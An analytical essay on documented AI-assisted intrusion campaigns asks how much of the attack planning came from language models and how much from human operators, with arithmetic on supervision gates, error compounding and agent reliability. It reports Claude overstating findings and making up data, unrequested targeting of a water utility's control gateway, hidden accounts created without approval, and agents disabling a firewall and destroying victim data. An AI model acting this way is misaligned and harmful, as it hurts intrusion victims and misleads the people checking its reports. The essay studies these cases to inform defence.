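The conversations are better evidence than the averages. Trend Micro concluded that the operator used Claude mainly as an assistant for separate tasks and did not fully delegate the work to it. These tasks included setting up a tunnel, scanning an internal network, searching a database for passwords and downloading a copy of the data. When Claude went in the wrong direction, the operator interrupted and corrected it. *USMCA in the age of AI* (Miranda, 2026) reports that Gambit likewise called the breach "a hybrid,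 human-directed operation".

A person can also direct an agent using ideas the agent supplied. The operator wanted as many government identities as possible, and asked Claude where else to find them and which other systems to search. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, took this as a sign that some of the break-ins were opportunistic. The operator also asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems. Miranda describes the operator as having apparently intermediate knowledge of cybersecurity and advanced skill with AI tools, but says the request for the taxpayer lookup tool was so vague that it showed little technical understanding.

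The operator chose the goal, while much of the tactical planning seems to have come from the models. The operator still did a lot of work over several weeks, asking useful questions, choosing among the answers and noticing when Claude had gone off course.

Some of the plan also took shape in notes Claude kept as it worked. The operator made a folder for each victim and told Claude to use it to record its progress and everything it learned. In later sessions, Claude could read these notes and continue the unfinished tasks. It was then working from the operator's cheat sheet, the operator's latest prompt and its own notes, so it would be hard to attribute the resulting plan to either the operator or Claude alone.

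Investigators can seldom examine a case this closely. Trend Micro found a second campaign, against financial organisations in Brazil, that used similar methods but was probably run by a different, Portuguese-speaking group. For that campaign, the company had attack scripts but reported no conversations. Some scripts contained an agent's written reasoning about what to do next. This shows that the agent was making choices during the attack, but it does not show what its operator had told it beforehand.

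Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, had a similar problem with related attacks in Mexico in April 2026. It saw the attackers run a series of numbered scripts, each apparently fixing a fault in an earlier one. It inferred from this pattern, and from a chat program on the attackers' server, that language models had written the workarounds.

### A second model to read the stolen data

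The operator also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyze information from the breached servers. A custom program collected details such as the servers' settings, running software and stored passwords, and sent them to the model. GPT-4.1 processed data from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers and produced 2,597 structured reports.

Sorting this material by hand would have slowed the attack considerably. The reports also included some of the planning. According to Simpson in Claims Journal, they specified "exactly which internal targets to attack next and what credentials to use". The operator then used GPT-4.1's output to give tasks to new Claude sessions. Gambit would count such a task as a human prompt, even if its content came almost entirely from another model. This is probably the best reason not to treat the 1,088 prompts as a measure of human planning.

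OpenAI said that it had identified the attacker's attempts to break its rules and banned the accounts, and that its tools had refused to comply. This is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports, unless OpenAI meant only the requests it had recognised as harmful. A request to summarise a server's settings looks much like ordinary IT work, so the model may have had little reason to refuse it.

### The water utility's control systems

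The strongest evidence that Claude contributed an idea of its own comes from the attack on Monterrey's water utility. Gambit asked Dragos to help investigate this attack, and Dragos examined more than 350 files from the campaign, mostly malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to gather information about it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between the office network and the systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

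Without being asked to look for such systems, Claude identified the gateway's purpose, rated it a valuable target and studied the manufacturer's documentation. It then compiled lists of likely passwords and ran a large automated login attempt. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* states that the attacker had no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and that the AI supplied that knowledge.

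The cheat sheet cannot easily explain this, although it might explain the steps Claude took on the civil registry server. General advice about intrusions might cover looking for important machines and trying likely passwords, but not the fact that this particular machine could lead to a city's water system. Claude added a possible target to an operation that, as far as investigators could tell, was meant to collect data about people. By the usual definition, that is a contribution to strategy, although the operator could still ignore it.

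It is weaker evidence against Kambhampati's view, since Claude could have adapted what it had read. The product had public documentation, and guessing passwords is one of the oldest methods of attack. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques and said that current models do not give attackers new capabilities against industrial systems. Its caution is more credible because it sells protection for these systems and would have gained more attention from a bolder claim.

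The login attempt failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the control systems. The attacker also failed to spread through the utility's office network, which SOCRadar attributes to better patching, maintenance and password practices. Trend Micro saw similar failures in other cases, where the agent could not find a way further into a well-configured network and the attackers gave up, no matter who had made the plan.

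## Software that runs the attack and a person who approves each stage

In the Mexican campaign, the operator watched Claude work and stepped in when it made mistakes. GTG-1002, the espionage group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state in November 2025, used orchestration software that ran each attack and stopped at preset points for a person to approve the next stage.

### The campaign and its software

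Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. The group had targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. SC Media put the success rate at roughly 10–17%, which would mean three to five victims, and said the low rate could reflect either good defences or the limits of the AI.

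The software connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools, such as network scanners and password crackers. Claude broke each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to subagents, other instances of Claude that were each given only their own part of the work. The software combined results from many sessions and saved each attack's progress, so an attack could stop and resume days later without anyone reconstructing what had happened.

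Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building this software was the hardest part of the operation and took the most human work, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Once it was ready, an operator could enter a target and click a button. Earlier in 2025, researchers at New York University had built a similar framework and used it to automate much of a ransomware attack, which is evidence from outside Anthropic that such a system can work.

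People chose the targets and built software that took each attack through a series of phases, and Claude planned within each phase, deciding what to examine and try. The phases follow the usual order of an intrusion, so nobody had to devise one. A model that can plan only a few hours ahead could still be useful in a system like this, because the software or a person would then take over. The campaign doesn't show whether Claude could have planned further ahead.

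### The six phases

In the first phase, a person chose a target and entered it into the software. The operators also misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Claude had almost no part in this phase, and the phase had no separate approval step because a person was already making the decision.

Claude did nearly all of the second phase, reconnaissance. It catalogued the targets' exposed systems, studied how users logged in to them and looked for possible weaknesses. It worked on several targets at once and kept separate records for each. Klein told CyberScoop that Claude then sent the operator a list of its findings and did not start testing those systems until a person had reviewed it.

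In the third phase, Claude looked for a flaw, wrote code to exploit it, tested the code on the target's systems and reported the results. A person read the report and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. This approval step kept Claude from entering the network until the person agreed, but the target could have noticed the attack before then. In an example of this phase that Anthropic published, Claude went from the first scan to a tested attack without stopping, so the review after reconnaissance that Klein described may not always have happened.

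In the fourth phase, Claude collected passwords and other credentials inside the victim's network, worked out which systems they gave access to, and used them to spread. A person authorised the use of the stolen credentials and gave separate approval for particularly sensitive systems. Claude chose where to go next based on what it discovered, and did not need permission for every new machine.

Anthropic considered the fifth phase, data collection, the most autonomous. In its example, Claude logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details, downloaded the results, sorted them by their value to an intelligence service and wrote a summary. A person then approved the final selection of data to take out. This was the only approval in the example, and Claude had already created a hidden account for getting back in. If the example is complete, nobody separately approved creating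 that account, although it could affect the victim long after the theft.

The last phase was documentation, though Claude produced it throughout the campaign. It recorded the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the methods that had worked. No person had to approve this phase. Anthropic found evidence that the group then handed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. Those teams may have done a lot of work that Anthropic could not see.

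The person approving each stage sometimes said very little. The Verge reported that Klein gave the Wall Street Journal examples such as "Yes, continue" and "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?" The second reply does more than give permission, because it tells Claude that something may be wrong. The person was doing part of a critic's job in LLM-Modulo, so by Kambhampati's Clever Hans argument they deserve some of the credit for what Claude got right.

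### How many attacks one person could supervise

The time estimates Anthropic published for its two examples are enough to work out how many strands of work (such as attacks on separate targets) one person could keep going at once. If Claude works for *m* minutes between reviews and each review takes *h* minutes, the person can manage about *m* ÷ *h* strands.

| | Finding a flaw and breaking in | Extracting a database |
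|---|---|---|
| Claude's work | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 6 hours |
| Person's work | 2 to 10 minutes | 5 to 20 minutes |
| Fewest strands | 60 ÷ 10 = 6 | 120 ÷ 20 = 6 |
| Most strands | 240 ÷ 2 = 120 | 360 ÷ 5 = 72 |
| Strands at the midpoints | 150 ÷ 6 = 25 | 240 ÷ 12.5 = about 19 |

At the midpoints of the ranges in the first example, one person could supervise attacks on 25 targets, which is most of GTG-1002's list. This assumes that the person does nothing else, loses no time switching between targets and receives reports at even intervals. In practice, several reports would sometimes arrive together, and some attacks would have to wait.

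The number of gates also gives a rough estimate of the operator's time. Anthropic wrote that people had to intervene at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each hacking campaign. If a campaign means an attack on one target, and each decision took 2 to 20 minutes, a person spent between 8 minutes and 2 hours on each target, or between 4 and 60 hours on 30 targets. The total is probably well below 60 hours, since most of the attacks failed and may never have reached the later gates. But even 60 hours would be only 12 to 20 hours of review per successful intrusion, so the attacks can be worth the operator's time even when most of them fail.

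However, these review times may be too short for careful checking. Anthropic also wrote that Claude sometimes claimed to have succeeded when it had not, so the operators had to validate its results carefully. An operator can read a summary in two minutes, but can hardly find out in that time whether a list of stolen passwords works. Either the published times leave out some of the checking, or the operators checked less than they needed to.

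Gates also make the software's progress depend on its operators' working hours. According to Klein, the usage logs showed that the group mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. and took weekends off. If an operator started the first kind of task at 6 p.m., Claude would reach the gate by about 10 p.m. and then wait until morning. A group that wanted its agents to work all night would need operators on a night shift, or fewer gates.

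### How much faster a single attack could be

Supervising 25 attacks at once does not make any one of them 25 times faster. The part that people still do limits the speed of a single attack. If *p* is the share of the original working time that the model takes over, and the rest takes as long as before, the greatest possible speed-up is:

1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. If that means 80–90% of the time people would have needed, the attack can be at most 5 times faster at 80% and 10 times faster at 90%, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose an attack used to take 100 hours and Claude takes over 90 of them. People still need 10 hours for the rest, so the attack can be at most 10 times faster, even if Claude finishes its part instantly. If Claude needs 10 hours for its part, the whole attack takes 20 hours and is only 5 times faster.

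A faster attack gives defenders less time to notice the intruder and respond, while an operator who can run more attacks at once can target organisations that previously weren't worth the effort. GTG-1002's arrangement probably did more to increase the number of attacks than their speed, because each one still had to wait for a person several times.

Klein estimated that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about 10 people. If one operator replaced such a team, the human work fell by 90%, which matches the top of Anthropic's range. But both estimates come from Anthropic, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

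It also probably leaves out the time people spent building the software. Suppose each attack would take 100 hours by hand and 10 with the software, and building the software takes 500 hours. For 30 targets, people would work 800 hours instead of 3,000, which is less than a fourfold reduction. For three targets, they would work 530 hours instead of 300, because building the software would take more time than it saved. An operator who can download a ready-made framework avoids most of this work, which is one reason the difficulty of building the first one may not protect anyone for long.

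### Effort, time and important decisions

Anthropic used the figure of 80–90% for three things. In its full report, it gave this as the AI's share of "tactical work", with people contributing 10–20% of "total effort". In its shorter summary, it gave the figure as the AI's share of the whole campaign. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, testified in December 2025 that the attackers had automated about 80–90% of "the work that previously required humans to do", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

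These figures can't all measure the same thing. If Claude did 90% of the tactical work, people did the other 10% and the strategy. If tactical work made up, say, 80% of the total effort, Claude's share of the total would be 72% and people's 28%. The two figures in the full report add up only if choosing targets and building the software took almost no effort, but Klein said that building the software was the hardest part.

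At the midpoints of Anthropic's two examples, the person accounted for about 4% and 5% of the combined working time. The person's share of the work could be higher or lower, because an hour of Claude's time and an hour of a hacker's time may produce very different amounts. These percentages also don't show that an attack became 20 or 25 times faster, because the calculation doesn't include how long the attack would have taken without Claude.

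Neither measure shows who made the important decisions. A judge may need only ten minutes to approve a search warrant that took detectives weeks to prepare, but the search can't legally go ahead without the judge's signature. GTG-1002's operators similarly spent little time reviewing each stage, but they decided whom to attack, whether to break in, whether to use the stolen credentials and what data to take. Claude made far more decisions, most of them about details such as which system to examine next.

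| Measure | What it compares | People's share in GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | The amount of work each side did | 10–20%, by Anthropic's estimate |
| Time | The minutes each side worked | About 4–5% at the midpoints of the two examples |
| Important decisions | Who could start, stop or redirect the attack | Most of them |

An operator could also approve everything without reading it. As with GTG-2002, Anthropic did not report how often the operators rejected or changed what Claude proposed. The published times are consistent with either an operator who carefully read good summaries or a careless one.

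An agent that does much of the work in an attack may not produce much of the impact. In 2026 Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent, running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, found targets, obtained attack tools and started attacks without human intervention. The attacker also exploited systems by hand, and the confirmed impact came from this manual work.

### Doubts about the 80–90% figure

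Many outside researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. The argument often centred on 90%, the top of its range, as in the headline of Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, doubted that figure because it is hard to link the phases of a complex attack without people checking the results. She called the operation "a hybrid model" and thought existing scripts could have achieved similar efficiency, according to Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought the account was probably overstated.

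Mitrokotsa and Anthropic both describe Claude doing the technical work while people supervised the critical decisions, and Klein himself said the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which probably describes it better than any percentage. The remaining disagreement is about how much people had to correct Claude and whether older tools could have done the same job.

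*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports a stronger criticism, that independent researchers had found agents unable to carry out multi-step tasks without human input. That finding now looks outdated, because by September 2026 Anthropic had described the ShinyHunters affiliate whose agents did nearly all the work. That case doesn't prove the figure for GTG-1002, but it makes a high degree of automation much more plausible.

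Anthropic said it based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not publish a calculation. At the operation's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic originally wrote thousands per second in its summary and corrected it the next day. Nobody can type even several requests per second, so software must have been sending them. But conventional hacking tools are also very fast, and speed alone doesn't show how much judgement Claude exercised or how often a person redirected it.

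Anthropic also reported that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out. The company saw this as a sign that Claude was analysing stolen material, since an adviser would have written more explanation for people to read. This is reasonable evidence about what Claude was doing, but nobody could calculate a figure like 80% or 90% from it.

### Missing technical evidence

The critics had a stronger case about the lack of technical evidence. A security specialist who writes as djnn found that Anthropic's report had none of the details a threat report normally contains, such as internet addresses, identifiers for malicious files and the names of the attackers' tools. The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one from October 2025 by the security company Volexity, which also concluded that a China-linked group was using language models but included technical indicators. Anthropic did not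 answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical information, according to the outlet's article *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. Graham also told Congress that the company had shared them with partners. This may have helped some defenders, but nobody else could check the account.

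Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated, where Claude had made things up and how often people had to intervene. Indicators of compromise would not have answered those questions, which bear on the 80–90% figure. An internet address, for example, can help confirm that an attack happened but can't show whether a person or a model chose the next step. To determine that, outsiders would need at least part of the conversation logs, like the ones Trend Micro found in the Mexican case.

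Others doubted the attribution to Chinese state hackers. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could use their own, and suggested that they may have wanted to be noticed. In support of the attribution, Klein cited the choice of targets, a break in activity during a Chinese holiday, and similarities with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese groups. China's Foreign Ministry said that the country does not support hacking. The question of who was responsible has little bearing on how the people and Claude divided the work.

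MITRE later added the campaign to its ATT&CK database. The entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, supplies the list of techniques that djnn had found missing, but it closely follows Anthropic's account and relies on a single source for the techniques. It makes the case easier to compare with others but adds no independent evidence that the campaign happened as Anthropic described.

### Anthropic's analysis of June 2026

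Anthropic revisited the campaign in a June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100, although Guru and colleagues found that it had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. They concluded that the group stood out for how its software linked the techniques together.

Anthropic and its critics largely agree on this point. Kevin Beaumont complained that the techniques were all off-the-shelf. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, called the attacks "trivial" but found it worrying that AI largely drove the orchestration. But the score of 100 can't show how much Claude did, because it already includes the model's contribution.

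The new analysis gave more detail about Claude's decisions inside the victims' networks. Claude adapted to systems that Anthropic described as unanticipated, and it prepared tens of thousands of internal records for removal. The adaptation is better evidence of tactical planning than the speed of the requests, because a fixed script would probably have failed on systems its author had not expected. But approximate retrieval could also explain it, as with the ShinyHunters intrusions.

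In November 2025 Anthropic listed exfiltration among the activities that Claude performed largely autonomously, with a person approving the final selection of data. In its June 2026 analysis, the company described the person's role more precisely, saying that a person had directed the final download to the attackers' machine. It took this as a sign that the operator had kept control of the consequential decisions. The shorter version of the analysis, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), says that the model needed human input only "at a few key moments". Neither version repeats the 80–90% figure or explains how Anthropic arrived at it.

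## Checking the model's work and recovering from its mistakes

GTG-1002's operators had to check the reports they approved. Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings during the campaign and occasionally made up data. Claude reported obtaining passwords that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. Anthropic called the need to check every result an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

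Anthropic did not publish an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how much time the operators spent checking Claude's work. But even a low rate matters in a long operation. GTG-1002's software saved Claude's findings and used them to assign further work, so an agent that made no mistakes itself could still spend hours on a system that Claude had earlier misidentified as valuable.

### Why long tasks magnify errors

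Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, the agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance that all 30 steps succeed is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% per step it would be 74%.

Now suppose that a perfect checker reviews the work after every five steps, and the agent redoes any block that contains a mistake. The agent gets a block of five right 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so it needs an average of about 1.29 attempts per block. The six blocks then take about 39 steps on average (6 × 5 × 1.29), nine more than without the checker, and the final result is always correct.

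A less careful checker might miss a fifth of the faulty blocks. On any attempt, 77.4% of blocks are sound and 4.5% are faulty but pass (a fifth of the remaining 22.6%). About 94.5% of passing blocks are therefore sound, and the chance that all six are sound is about 71%.

The table shows what happens when the reviews are more or less frequent.

| Review after | Average steps, perfect checker | Average reviews, perfect checker | Chance of a sound result if the checker misses a fifth of faulty work |
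|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 32 | 32 | 73% |
| Every 5 steps | 39 | 8 | 71% |
| Every 10 steps | 50 | 5 | 69% |
| All 30 steps | 140 | 5 | 58% |

Frequent reviews mainly reduce how much work the agent has to redo. The quality of the result depends more on how reliably the checker catches errors. If the checker missed half of the faulty five-step blocks, the result would be sound only 44% of the time.

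This arithmetic assumes that every step is equally likely to fail, that failures are independent, that the agent can always retry a block, and that the checker never rejects good work. Most of these assumptions are false in real intrusions. Some mistakes are harmless, while others alert the defenders and make a second attempt impossible. An agent that failed because it lacked some knowledge will probably fail again in the same way.

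GTG-1002's campaigns each had four to six decision points, which is close to the second row of the table. But a person who spends two minutes on a summary may well miss more than a fifth of its faults.

Software can do some of this checking without a person. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. With 20 discs it takes just over a million moves. Their system asked a language model for one move at a time and repeated each question until one answer was ahead of every other by a set number of votes, *k*. It also threw out badly formatted answers, which tended to be wrong. If the model is right with probability *p* and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong, the chance that the vote picks the right move is:

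1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*) ÷ *p*)ᵏ)

If the model gets each step right 95% of the time and an answer needs a lead of three votes to be accepted, the correct answer wins 99.985% of the time. Thirty steps would then all succeed 99.6% of the time. This would take about 100 calls to the model instead of 30. The system completed the whole puzzle without an error, using a fairly small model.

Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Meyerson and colleagues also assumed that somebody had already divided the task into steps, and an intruder seldom has such a list. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* found that majority voting barely helped on its running-total test, where the model had to do many steps in one go. Voting on a long answer happens too late to stop early mistakes in it.

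### Ord's half-life for AI agents

In the 95% example, step 30 is no riskier than step 1. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that something similar was roughly true of real agents. He used data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR had given agents 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and recorded how long each one takes a person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which the agent succeeds half the time.

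In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, so its 50% horizon is a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The agent in the 30-step example has a half-life of 13.5 steps.

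Ord's model fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one fewer parameter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 59 minutes. From that, Ord's model predicted that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, while METR had measured 80% success at 15 minutes. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. Human success rates fell more slowly with task length, perhaps because people correct more of their errors.

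A constant failure rate fits other figures less well. It implies that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third as long as its 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it was a sixth to a quarter as long.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind because of a new analysis that allowed the failure rate to vary. It used this formula for the chance of completing a task of length *t*, where *s* sets the agent's overall ability:

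exp(−(*t* ÷ *s*)ᵏ)

Here *k* describes how the failure rate changes during a task, not a number of votes. The rate is constant if *k* equals 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Ord reported values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. At 0.6, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% at a constant failure rate, but only 84% of six-minute tasks, compared with 93%.

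That conclusion may also be wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the failure rate can appear to fall over time even if it doesn't fall within any single task, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the rest. It completes 72% of the 10-minute tasks. A single constant failure rate would predict 26% for the 40-minute tasks, but the agent completes 41%, almost all of them from the easier group. Someone who saw only the averages would think the agent became more reliable as it went along.

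Running the same task twice helps separate the two explanations. If an agent nearly always gets the same result both times, the tasks must differ a lot in difficulty, and that difference explains more of the curve's shape. Zhao applied this idea to METR's data and found no evidence for any model that the failure rate falls within a task. For the five most capable models in METR's older data, the results suggested that the rate rises.

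Zhao lists several assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In METR's newer data, the result for the leading models disappears if the analysis includes only tasks that people were timed on. A rising rate could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. Researchers would have to test agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task to settle this.

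*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested models on keeping a running total. It planted wrong answers in the record of a model's earlier turns and found that models, including larger ones, became more likely to make new mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a single turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result implies that it got about 99.99% of the steps right.

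So agents based on recent reasoning models can probably follow a simple plan for far longer than the 95% example suggests. But adding numbers is much easier than breaking into a network, and an intruder has to handle surprises as well as repeated steps.

### Errors the computer reveals and errors that need judgement

METR's researchers read the records of failed runs and found that newer agents adapted to their mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that did not work. Agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information themselves.

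During an intrusion, an agent gets clear feedback on some mistakes. If it tries a wrong password, the login fails, and the agent can know within seconds. When GTG-1002's software tested for software flaws, a successful attack made the victim's system send back a signal. The agent needed no person to interpret either result, because the victim's own computers checked its work, as automated checkers do in LLM-Modulo.

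Publicly available information is harder to catch because it is accurate and would pass any technical test. Someone has to know that it is public, or think to check. Someone also has to know, or think to check, whether the model is right that one database is worth more than another or that a change to a system is safe. A second model can help, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

The ransomware group Aurora used Cursor, a programming agent running on Claude Sonnet, against 10 organisations between April and May 2026. Most of the agent's commands failed at first, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. The agent changed them and tried again. Some eventually worked, while others produced only a report of the attempts.

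The agent's confidence did not reliably predict its success. Satter (2026), in *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies*, quoted it rating one proposed attack's chance of success as "VERY HIGH". The hackers typed short orders such as "Find any working passwords", whose results are easy to check. Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, which found the chat logs, estimated that the agent probably made the hackers 30–50% faster, but Reuters could not establish how much the break-ins depended on it. An agent that usually fails at first could plausibly still save time, as long as it detects its failures quickly and the failures have only minor consequences.

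### The FortiGate campaign

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* describes an attacker with limited skills who let AI do much of the planning and ran into trouble whenever a plan did not match the target's actual systems. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries.

AWS described the attacker as a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money. It found no sign that they had exploited a flaw in the firewalls. The attacker searched for firewalls whose management pages were reachable from the internet and required only a password, then tried common passwords.

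A firewall's settings contain staff passwords and a description of the network behind it. The attacker copied these settings, used AI-written scripts to decode them, and logged in to the victims' internal networks. They then attacked the servers that store everyone's login details, and obtained all of those details at several organisations. They also targeted backup servers, which criminals often do before encrypting a victim's files and demanding a ransom. AWS did not report any encryption or ransom demands.

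The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. One wrote the tools and most of the plans, and the other provided plans when the attacker got stuck inside a network. The plans had step-by-step instructions, expected success rates, time estimates and a ranking of tasks, and some cited academic research on AI hacking agents. In one case the attacker gave the second service a full description of a victim's internal network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining systems.

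AWS found the AI's instructions technically accurate, but when conditions differed from the plan, the attacker could not fix a failed attack, adapt the code or think of another way in. According to their notes, attacks repeatedly failed because the victims had already patched the software or closed the connection, or were running a version the flaw did not affect. In the final notes on one victim, the attacker conceded that the most important systems were "well-protected".

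The AI's tools had similar weaknesses. The program for exploring victims' networks worked for the attacker's usual purpose but broke in unusual cases. Its code had comments that merely repeated function names, and more effort had gone into how the results looked than into how well the program worked. A skilled programmer would have noticed these faults but would also have needed the AI less.

When a target proved difficult, the attacker moved on to an easier one. AWS concluded that the attacker's advantage came from efficiency and scale, not greater technical skill. This is a problem for premise 2 of the argument about bad planners, that serious harm requires reliable long-range planning. Although models did much of the planning and it was not reliable enough for hard targets, the attacker still obtained every password in several organisations.

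The figure of 600 counts devices, and some organisations had several. Programs that guess common passwords existed long before language models, so the attacker might have got into many of these firewalls without AI. AI probably made more difference afterwards, when the attacker had to decode hundreds of files and explore unfamiliar networks. AWS wrote that so many custom tools would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

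AWS could see all this because the attacker had left plans, victims' data and source code on a publicly accessible server. More careful attackers may have worked the same way without being detected.

### Volume in place of reliability

If an attack succeeds against each target with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success among *n* targets is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

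If an attack works on 2% of targets, an attacker who tries 100 has an 87% chance of at least one success and will average two. An attack on a single chosen victim would need to work 87% of the time to have the same chance. If the success rate fell tenfold to 0.2%, the attacker would need about ten times as many targets, or roughly 1,000.

AWS did not say how many firewalls the attacker tried, so the success rate is unknown. If it were 2%, 600 successes would have taken about 30,000 attempts, which is not many for an automated search of the internet.

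Outcomes are seldom fully independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a software update has made the method useless everywhere, and that otherwise it works on 4% of targets. The average success rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success among 100 targets is 49%, compared with 87% if the outcomes were independent. Trying many targets works better when they are poorly protected for separate reasons, such as weak passwords.

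A campaign against online retailers shows how cheap it has become to attack many companies. Sela (2026) reported in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* that a criminal started 105 attacks between 10 and 15 September 2026 and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. If all 27 came from those 105 attacks, about a quarter succeeded. If each attempt cost $25, the criminal paid a little under $100 per compromised company. The criminal also took at least 600,000 unexpired card numbers from two companies.

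Investigators have to deal with false results too. The retail attacker's server held the agents' own reports of what they had achieved, and Sela distinguished these from direct evidence, such as stolen files and card-stealing code still running on victims' websites. GTG-1002's false discoveries show that a researcher who believed every report on a criminal's server could count break-ins that never happened.

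Making many attempts helps little when an operator needs one particular victim. A spy who wants a certain ministry's documents can't use another organisation's instead, and if one attempt on a network fails, later ones are likely to fail too because its defences stay much the same. In the Mexican campaign, the attacker failed to spread through Monterrey's water utility, and breaking into another utility would not have provided Monterrey's data. Each attempt also gives defenders and AI companies another chance to notice the attack.

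The planning ceiling may therefore protect a well-defended target from an operator who depends on a model's plans. It gives much less protection to the thousands of organisations with weak passwords, because an attacker needs to break into only a few of them and does not care which.

### Gambit's study of three attackers

Gambit Security's August 2026 study, summarised in Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing*, covered three unrelated attackers. A mistake by the AI could harm some of them more than others.

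The first was probably a ransomware operator, who used Claude Code to break into six organisations in late June 2026. At one, the operator asked Claude to sort the databases by importance, and Claude singled out the one in daily use and the store of client documents. The operator already had access to the systems, so Claude contributed its judgement about what was worth stealing. The operator could not have used a login or an error message to check whether the ranking was right.

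At an Australian energy utility, Claude tried to change a firewall's settings. When its first attempts failed, it downloaded the whole configuration, edited it and uploaded the new version. The firewall then became unreachable. Help Net Security does not mention any effect on the energy supply or say whether the operator had approved the change.

This error was easy to detect, but only after the damage was done. In the 30-step example, the agent could always redo a faulty block, but here it had probably lost its means of fixing the mistake. Knocking out a firewall is also a serious mistake for a criminal who wants to stay hidden. Claude also left descriptions of its work in victims' systems that could have exposed the attack. Victims suffer whether or not the agent makes mistakes, and a less reliable agent may do even more harm. In the retail campaign, for example, an agent destroyed a victim's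 data while cleaning up after itself.

The second attacker, Zerofot, collected passwords and access keys that people had accidentally left in public files. Its scanner, which the operator built with Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, downloaded exposed files, picked out anything that looked like a key and tried it on the service it belonged to. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, it gathered 2,975 working keys from 1,742 computers. Trying each key was a nearly perfect check, so the scanner could make any number of bad guesses and still produce a clean list.

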